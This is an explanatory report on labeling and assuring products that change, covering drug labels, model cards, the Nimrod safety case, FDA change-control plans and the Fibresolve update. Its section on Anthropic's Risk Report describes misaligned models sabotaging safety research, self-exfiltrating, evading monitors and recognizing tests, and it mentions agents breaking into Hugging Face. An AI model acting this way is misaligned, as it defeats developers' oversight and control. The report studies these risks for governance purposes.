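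Late discoveries like this are common. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event. The 123 events consisted of three withdrawals by manufacturers for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings added by the FDA and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Many of these events led to better instructions for a drug that stayed on sale, so the 32% isn't a rate of mistaken approvals. But it does suggest that labels often lack important information at approval.

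### Who can change a label

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* requires manufacturers to update a label when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading. They usually need the FDA's approval before making a major change, but a route called "changes being effected" lets them add or strengthen a warning based on new safety information as soon as they have filed the change. The FDA reviews the new text afterwards and can reject it. Manufacturers cannot add a new use this way. Merck could have used this route to warn about heart attacks while it was still negotiating with the FDA.

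In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held six to three that drug manufacturers remain responsible for their labels at all times, even after the FDA has approved the text. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, developed gangrene and lost her forearm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan entered an artery. The label mentioned this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which was safer than the direct injection she received. Wyeth argued that it had used the text the FDA approved. The Court ruled for Levine, finding that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning itself and had no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

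Makers of generic drugs have less freedom to change their labels, which must match the brand-name label. The Court therefore held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that they could not strengthen warnings on their own. A company that builds a product on another firm's AI model may have a similar problem, since it often depends on that firm to describe the model.

In 2002 the FDA could not order a change to rofecoxib's label, so it had to agree on the new text with Merck. Congress gave it authority to order safety changes to labels in 2007.

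A label limits the uses a manufacturer may promote, but doctors may prescribe the drug off-label, for uses the label doesn't list. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of US prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label. The FDA can require a warning about an unlisted use if that use is common and carries a significant risk, but the evidence behind the label may still not apply to patients treated off-label.

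### Labels for AI systems

In *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, legal scholar Gerke (2023) proposed a standard label for medical AI. Her example is a hypothetical Black patient whose dermatologist uses new software to check her moles. The software misses an early melanoma because its developer trained it mostly on pictures of white skin, and its labeling doesn't warn the dermatologist about this.

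Gerke's label has 11 parts and fits on one page. Some resemble parts of a drug label, including indications for use, warnings and alternatives. Others are specific to software:

- The model's version number and type, including whether it keeps learning
- Its performance at each test site, and whether researchers tested it on past records or on new patients
- The sources and diversity of its training and test data
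- Steps to take before use, such as checking the model on the hospital's own patients

For devices that change under a plan approved in advance, Gerke wants a "dynamic" label. The maker would update it continuously and notify users, for instance by phone or email. Otherwise, users could not tell which uses the current version's label covers. The FDA now asks makers with such plans to update their labeling when they carry out a change. *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) adds a simpler label for the front of the product, like those some countries have for food.

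Gerke answers the common objection that nobody reads labels by arguing that users should at least have the choice, and that regulators can test whether a label works. For example, the FDA required Apple to show that people could use its heart-rhythm app correctly after reading only the labeling. She also accepts that a label does not excuse a bad product, and thinks the FDA should have refused to authorize software like the program that failed Alicia.

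Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in 2024. Ghassemi said in MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like we do prescription drugs?* that a label should cover the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because medical records from the Covid-19 pandemic reflect unusual practices, and place matters because models often perform worse in a new location. For generative models, the manner of use matters most. A hospital might have a model that its developer has tested for turning clinical notes into billing codes. Staff could also ask it which patients should see a specialist, which is like using a drug off-label but requires no prescription. The billing tests would be little evidence of how well the model does that.

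AI developers already publish documents of this kind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed a short document that lists a model's intended uses and reports its performance separately for different groups of people. AI companies now accompany major releases with much longer "system cards" that cover safety tests of the model and its safeguards. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but they don't need approval for the release.

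US health software rules applied to a narrower group but required more. From January 2025, makers of certified electronic health record systems had to let users see 31 "source attributes" of the predictive models they supplied, including the training data, known risks and plans for updates. Because the rules required only disclosure, a model with poor results could meet them if its maker reported those results. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader cut to its certification rules.

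Drug labels differ from model cards because the FDA can refuse to let a drug on the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the agency requires experiments, the label includes their results, and reviewers examine the proposed label before approval. Whoever writes a model card usually chooses which tests to run and report. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the need for approval gives drug companies a strong reason to comply, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as an ordinary cost.

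### The difficulty of labeling something that changes

Rofecoxib was the same drug in 2004 as in 1999, so analysts could combine results from different years. AI developers lose this advantage whenever they replace a model. Suppose a company checks 3,000 random chatbot conversations each month for a year and finds no dangerous advice. If the model has stayed the same, the company can combine all 36,000 conversations and put the rate of dangerous advice below about 1 in 12,000. If it has released a new model every month, it has only 3,000 conversations from the current one and can only put that model's rate below about 1 in 1,000. A dynamic label could report the results for each version promptly, but it would not lower that limit.

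Regulators also need to decide what counts as one product. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulation is organized around an identifiable molecule. An AI model's risks can change with further training or with the software that other companies build around it. This makes it hard to tell when a model is new enough to need approval, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. According to the Cato Institute, Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went offline for weeks in 2026 over safety concerns, then returned with new guardrails that limit its abilities and switch to weaker models more often. A label written before the shutdown would no longer describe the model's behavior accurately, even though its name stayed the same.

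Drug regulators also know better than AI testers what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can measure it, while AI testers look mainly for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't consider a large enough fall in house prices. They think better testing could solve some of these problems, and don't regard them as proof that approval is impossible for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval and urges governments to seriously consider it for the most advanced models.

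One way around the difficulty is to label a particular application instead of the general model. The AI Now Institute calls "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor", but thinks the agency's methods could work for applications, because evaluators can test a product's safety and benefits for a specific use. They would still need good documentation of the underlying model. Such a label would suit the intensive care alarm, which has one task and a limited group of patients. It would be less useful for a general chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

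Drug regulators also deal with products that change. Flu vaccine makers regularly update the virus strains, and the FDA accepts the new versions without new trials of effectiveness as long as the manufacturing process stays the same. It relies on evidence from earlier versions because it has reason to expect the new one to behave similarly. An AI developer could make the same argument after a small retraining, but it would need to show that the retraining had only small effects, because even a small change to a model's training can alter its behavior in ways nobody intended.

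Labels can be useful even when products don't need approval. The US required truthful drug labels in 1906, decades before manufacturers had to prove that their products worked. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1916 government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake oil liniment and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley was fined $20. The chemists could check the liniment's contents without knowing whether snake oil cured anything. An AI label could allow similar checks if it identified the exact version and reported results that an outsider could reproduce.

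Revising a description after release depends on someone continuing to do studies, and drug companies often don't finish the ones they have promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

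## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and arguments about AI models

A drug label gives researchers' findings but not the reasons they make the drug safe enough to sell. The FDA's reviewers work those out from the manufacturer's application. In some industries the maker has to set out the reasoning itself in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The aerospace, rail and nuclear industries use them too, and at least one AI developer now publishes something similar.

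### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and an argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. These apply only within a stated context, which covers the intended use and the operating envelope.

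For example, the maker of the intensive care alarm might claim that version 1 is acceptably safe for warning nurses about adult patients. The context is that nurses are always on the ward and that the bedside monitors keep their own alarms. The maker then makes three smaller claims:

- The software catches at least 72% of emergencies, according to a test on past patient records.
- It cannot silence the bedside monitors, according to an inspection of how the devices connect.
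- False alarms are rare enough that nurses keep responding, according to a trial on two wards.

The argument connecting these claims is that the software only adds to the hospital's existing warnings, so if it misses an emergency, the patient is no worse off than without it.

A defeater is a reason why part of a safety case might fail. It can contradict a claim, as when a nurse ignores a real emergency after a night of false alarms. It can undermine the evidence, for instance if the past records came from a hospital with healthier patients. Or it can break the argument even if every test result is correct. For example, nurses who trust the software may check on patients less often, and then a missed emergency does leave the patient worse off. A good safety case includes the defeaters its authors could find, each with an answer or a note that it remains open.

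A safety case differs from a checklist, where the authority decides in advance what the maker must do and an inspector confirms that the maker did it. A checklist is quicker, and two inspectors will usually agree, but whoever writes it has to know the likely failures already. With a safety case, the maker has to work out what could go wrong with its own product, and the assessor looks for defeaters that the maker missed. An inspector with a checklist might check whether the maker tested the alarm on 1,000 patients, but probably wouldn't check whether nurses would visit those patients less often.

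### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the independent review of the loss and published it in 2009.

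The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate, but Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

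The hot pipe was on the list of hazards. But BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot pipe was among them. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately withheld these figures from the ministry. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports, so nobody challenged the argument.

Haddon-Cave concluded that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to support that conclusion. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he judged the result "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also thought that military safety cases in general had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

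Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but much of it predated changes to the aircraft and how the RAF used it. Engineers fitted the original hot-air pipe in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and made air-to-air refueling equipment permanent in about 1989. Each change made a fire more likely. In his speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave described heavier use from the late 1990s and growing maintenance problems as the fleet aged. He also mentioned fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. An assessor looking for defeaters could have asked what the leaking fuel might touch.

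### Keeping the argument up to date

The Nimrod's major modifications came about ten years apart, while an AI product can change every week. Lee and colleagues note that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. They propose reusable patterns of argument for AI systems, including one called "continuous evolution" for updating and redeploying a system. In their scheme, developers evaluate the system repeatedly and link each safety claim to current measurements, which safety engineers often call safety performance indicators. For the alarm, one indicator could be the share of warnings that nurses answer within a minute, which would show whether the claim about false alarms still holds.

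*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a safety case could be updated as a system changes. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site and measures radiation. Two kinds of monitor check the safety case while the robot works. One checks assumptions engineers made during design, such as how the sensors behave. The other tracks a confidence score for each claim, and a claim is reopened if its score falls below a set threshold, for example 0.95.

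A software update or a persistent warning starts a wider review. Engineers collect the changes, logs and incident reports, then classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They decide which missing evidence to replace first based on its cost and how critical the claim is to safety. Each claim with new evidence gets a new version number.

If the maker retrained the alarm in June, the claim that the alarm cannot silence the bedside monitors would still be valid, provided the connection between the devices had not changed. The 72% claim would be invalid until the maker tested the new version. The claim about nurses would be uncertain, because the new version might give false alarms at different times or for different patients. The maker could repeat the test on records straight away and decide whether to run another trial on the wards.

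This takes less work than rebuilding the whole case, but someone has to know what the change affected. That is easier to work out for a robot with separate components than for a language model, where retraining for one purpose can alter answers on an unrelated subject. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part used before deployment. Their software rewrites parts of the argument when the results of a mathematical check change, but the monitors and the review process are still designs.

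In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest writing down the conditions under which each learned component should work, such as sensor quality and response time. Developers would revise these conditions along with the model. The component would report "unknown" when a condition fails, as an intensive care alarm could when a sensor comes loose. Aircraft use related monitors to limit what adaptive controls can do.

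A maker can also argue that a new version is no worse than an old one, which is useful when there are no agreed right answers to test against. The choice of old version matters, though. Afdideh and colleagues compared each retrained sepsis model with the original. If they had compared it with the previous version instead, four updates could each have lost the permitted 0.015, lowering sensitivity from 0.723 to 0.663 without triggering a review. Showing that version 2 is as good as version 1 also doesn't help much if nobody had good evidence that version 1 was safe.

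### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed safety arguments about AI models so far. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report considers what could happen if such a model used its access to an organization's systems to raise the risk of serious harm, for example by altering the results of safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The argument covers two models as of July 15, 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one, "Model 2".

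Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which shows up across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only with particular ones. Its eight main claims are:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment exists that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
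| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately | Low |

The risk from each kind of misalignment depends roughly on how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so for that kind it relies on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mainly on claim 3, because it has much less confidence in the safeguards.

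Many of the other claims depend on claim 1, which concerns "covert capabilities", a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control it. If models are bad at this, finding no signs of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but it is much weaker evidence if they are good at it.

Part of Claim 5 concerns harm that Anthropic could reverse. The argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. For example, if the monitors had a 10% chance of catching any single attempt, they would catch at least one of 20 attempts about 88% of the time, but at least one of two attempts only 19% of the time. A more capable model might succeed in fewer attempts. The calculation also assumes that the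 chances of detection are independent. If all 20 attempts went through the same gap in the monitoring, the extra attempts would not make detection more likely.

Anthropic lists several defeaters itself. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic also became less confident in the part of claim 3 that relies on severe misalignment being unlikely unless someone trains a model to be misaligned. Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. Readers therefore knew about this gap, whereas the ministry officials who accepted BAE's work did not know what it had left unresolved.

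In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

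This review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

### How long the argument can last

Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions about July's models, but their reasons have different implications for later ones. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, the same argument might apply to a more capable model with similar training. What researchers call an inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do enough damage, no longer holds once a model can. The more a safety case relies on inability, the sooner it will be out of date as models become more capable.

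The tests behind an inability argument can also become too easy. Failing a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a test that models already pass cannot provide that evidence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research and development had saturated, meaning that they could no longer distinguish between strong models. The company still rated the risk from automated research and development as low, but with less conviction than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with that rating for the models of July 15 but thought they might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

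As models become more capable, claim 1 also becomes weaker, and so does the evidence for the other claims. A more capable model may be better at hiding what it does, so the same clean test results would justify less confidence. Researchers could respond with better monitoring or with methods for examining a model's internal workings, but the resulting new argument would need its own assessment.

Experience in use doesn't solve this either, because, as with the Nimrod's flying record, it applies to a later version only to the extent that the two versions are similar. In a March 2026 review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but not necessarily about later models.

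Anthropic has tried to specify in advance when its risk assessments apply. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's later report on a model called Mythos Preview has one section on observations that could change the assessment and another on extending it to future models. These sections partly serve the same purpose as the triggers that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, but people have to notice when a trigger applies.

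A safety case for an AI model may not stay current for long. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, and by then Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5. A certificate that relied on a model's inability to cause serious harm would need to list the capabilities that would invalidate it, and someone would have to test for them before each release. An expiry date alone would not be enough, because a much more capable model could arrive before then. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on this kind of risk even over a period of months.

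### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long criticized safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and the Nimrod is a clear example. One response is to require the people who write a safety case to search for defeaters, which are reasons its argument might fail. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that they would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them shorter and easier to understand. A developer's own analysis can sometimes reach an unwelcome conclusion, as when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

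The Nimrod had an independent assessor, so having one is not enough protection. Assessors also need the time, access and freedom to find problems. METR's November review was an improvement in this respect. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and although the company could still remove nonpublic information, METR had the right to tell readers if it did so and whether any findings depended on the removed material. METR has also been willing to reject an argument, finding in a review published in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

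Critics also say that safety cases rarely make clear how confident anyone should be. "Somewhat unlikely" may mean 20% to one reader and 40% to another, and it isn't obvious how to combine eight such judgments. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention three approaches to scoring confidence. Bayesian networks update probabilities as evidence arrives, Dempster–Shafer theory can leave some belief unassigned when evidence is missing, and Baconian methods base confidence on how many of the known doubts have been eliminated. However, in 2017 the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed techniques for calculating confidence and showed that they could give implausible results.

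A score might still help engineers notice change. If confidence in a claim drops from 0.97 to 0.90 after an update, they have a reason to re-examine the claim, even if neither number is an accurate probability. It would be much riskier to approve a product because its score was above 0.95.

There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and governments often introduce safety cases alongside other reforms, so their separate effect is hard to measure. Haddon-Cave defended the method, though not the way people had applied it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This isn't strong evidence that the method works, because supporters can say the same after almost any failure, although it is plausible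 here since the hazard was already on BAE's list.

AI developers could provide better evidence by making claims that later results could prove wrong. For instance, a company could predict how often its monitors will catch planted attempts at sabotage, then publish the result for each new model. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims that outsiders can clearly verify or falsify. She adds that even good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

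## The US plan for changes approved in advance: a lung-disease test that was retrained

Medical device makers in the United States can make testable claims about versions that don't exist yet. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker lists the changes it expects to make to its device and the tests each change must pass. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and if it authorizes both, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without a new submission.

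FDA proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Without a plan, a significant change usually requires a new 510(k), which compares the device with one already on sale, or, for the highest-risk devices, a supplement to the original approval. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 of these supplements for 1,678 devices by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Under section 515C, the maker doesn't have to file either one if the change is consistent with its authorized plan.

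FDA published its final guidance on plans for changes to AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, so a maker may propose a different approach. But if a maker departs from a plan that FDA has authorized, the agency can generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and may seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

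### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

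The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, shown here with invented entries for the intensive care alarm:

| Component | What the maker specifies | Possible entry for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test data away from developers | Use records from ten hospitals, with three reserved for testing |
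| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain after every 20,000 new patients |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity no more than 2 points below the original |
| Update procedure | How it will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results | Notify nurses a week ahead, and restore the old version if missed emergencies increase |

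FDA wants the maker to link every listed change to the relevant methods in the protocol. If a new version misses an acceptance criterion, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, someone mislabeled the test records. But the maker investigates its own failure, and a maker that keeps finding reasons to repeat a test will eventually pass by luck.

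The last part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes, first individually and then together. Suppose the alarm's plan allows both retraining and a new brand of bedside monitor. Each change might lower sensitivity by one point, which could be acceptable on its own. The maker also has to consider a version with both changes, which might lower sensitivity by two points or more.

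### Inside the plan, outside it, or not carried out as written

FDA describes three kinds of change that may be suitable for a plan:

- Improvements in measured performance, usually from retraining on more data of the same type
- New inputs or sources of input, such as a patient's age or scans from another company's machine
- Some changes in use, such as adapting the device to a group within the approved population once the maker has enough data about them

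A plan can't take a device outside its intended use. FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients for which it is authorized) would be hard to assess in advance. Because the agency considers risk, it may accept a change for one device and reject the same change for another.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so the plan allows the maker to retrain the model for these patients and adapt it to individual hospitals. FDA permits such site-specific changes if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. The maker in the example collects the new data, checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and harmful events, and meets its criteria. It can then install the new version at the relevant hospitals, update the labeling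 and record the change without filing anything with FDA.

In a variation on this example, the maker retrains the model for the same purpose but can't use the reference standard in its protocol. A reference standard is the accepted answer against which a maker scores its model, such as a diagnosis by a panel of doctors. If the maker uses a different one, it needs a new submission even though the change was on its list, because it didn't follow the method FDA had agreed to for establishing that the new version was safe.

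A change that isn't in the plan falls under the normal rules. The maker may only have to document a minor change, but must file a new submission for one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's example is software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well, which it does just as accurately. The maker still has to file, because nobody has reviewed whether the software is safe for that purpose.

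### Fibresolve before the update

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to distinguish IPF from the more than 200 other interstitial lung diseases. The software outputs either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result along with the other evidence.

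FDA authorized the first version in 2024, but with considerable reservations. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, Imvaria tested the software on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The software suggested IPF for 41% of the patients who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly didn't suggest it for 87% of those who didn't (its specificity). A panel of five experts, who saw the scans and medical charts but no biopsy results, had a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 96%.

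FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had defined success. The company had required a specificity above 80% and a sensitivity no worse than the experts'. But the experts followed strict criteria for diagnosing IPF, so they missed many cases and made few false diagnoses. Imvaria had made both targets easier to reach by comparing only sensitivity with the experts and using a lower standard for specificity. The scans were also from 2005 to 2018, and FDA was unsure how well the results would apply to modern equipment. It concluded that the software offered a "small probable benefit" and required a further study after release.

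The original authorization didn't mention a change plan. Imvaria later resubmitted the device with one, which FDA cleared in November 2025. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model architecture, use new training data, and add inputs alongside the CT scan. For each change, Imvaria has to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the prior one, using the same statistical standards as in the original authorization, presumably including the ones FDA had criticized.

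"Model architecture modification" could cover almost any new neural network. The public summary is much more specific about the extra inputs, which could be age, sex and lung function tests, so Imvaria seems to have known fairly precisely what it wanted to add. The full plan is confidential and may be more specific about the architecture too.

### Testing version 2

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper, which describes the plan as part of the original authorization, but FDA's records show that the plan came later.

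Version 2 keeps the original neural network and adds a vision transformer, a type of network that weighs the parts of an image against one another. The new network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the outputs of the two networks, but uses version 1 alone if any of this patient information is missing. Imvaria trained the new network on the same group of patients as the original.

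The company then ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original test, none of whom were in the training data. The most relevant results are for the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type Fibresolve is meant to analyze.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
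| Specificity, thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Imvaria had to show only that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than its comparator, not that it was better. That limit is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, at which a new version still counts as no worse. Because chance affects any test, the whole range of plausible differences (new version minus comparator) had to stay above −10 points, not just the measured difference.

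Version 2 passed easily. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to 3.7).

The improvement is less certain. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, and version 1 identified 34. The versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF cases. The test included 29 patients without a lung capacity measurement, for whom version 2 gave version 1's answer.

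Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patient groups can't affect it. But the evaluation of version 2 then has the same weaknesses as the original evaluation. The newest scans were eight years old when the paper appeared, so the results don't answer FDA's question about modern equipment. If Imvaria uses these patients for later versions too, its developers may gradually learn which changes improve results on these particular patients. FDA asks makers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

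The 10-point margin is also wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. With enough test patients, a version with a sensitivity of 32% could pass, although it would find about a fifth fewer cases than version 1. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, Imvaria based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. By the same reasoning, a smaller original study would have justified a looser margin, because its confidence interval would have been wider. It would be better to base the margin on how many additional missed diagnoses doctors and patients could accept.

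### How small losses add up

Small permitted losses can add up over several updates, as they could have with the sepsis model. Suppose the alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and its plan allows each new version to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last. If the maker releases five updates, each 1.9 points worse than the last, every update meets the plan's limit, but sensitivity falls to 80.5%.

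| Version | Sensitivity | Difference from last version | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | | |
| 2 | 88.1% | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 86.2% | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| 4 | 84.3% | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| 5 | 82.4% | −1.9 | −7.6 |
| 6 | 80.5% | −1.9 | −9.5 |

Every update stays within the margin, but the alarm now misses 195 of every 1,000 emergencies instead of 100. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when they test each new drug against the most recent one that passed, and accept a slightly worse result each time.

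The table shows the true sensitivity of each version. If a version were really 1.9 points worse, even a large test could rarely rule out a loss of 2 points, so a proper non-inferiority test would usually reject it. A maker that looks only at measured averages doesn't have this protection.

In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found that even proper tests don't prevent bio-creep entirely (*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*). They required each update to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The simulated maker proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the researchers compared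 each version only with the last approved one, performance consistently declined.

The maker in this simulation might have a good reason for its changes, such as making the software cheaper or easier to explain by using fewer inputs. But Feng and colleagues point out that companies have sometimes changed medical products mainly to extend a patent or make comparison harder for competitors.

Frequent testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable version will pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, and a maker submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A software maker can produce 20 versions much faster than a drug company can produce 20 drugs.

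### Choosing what to compare with

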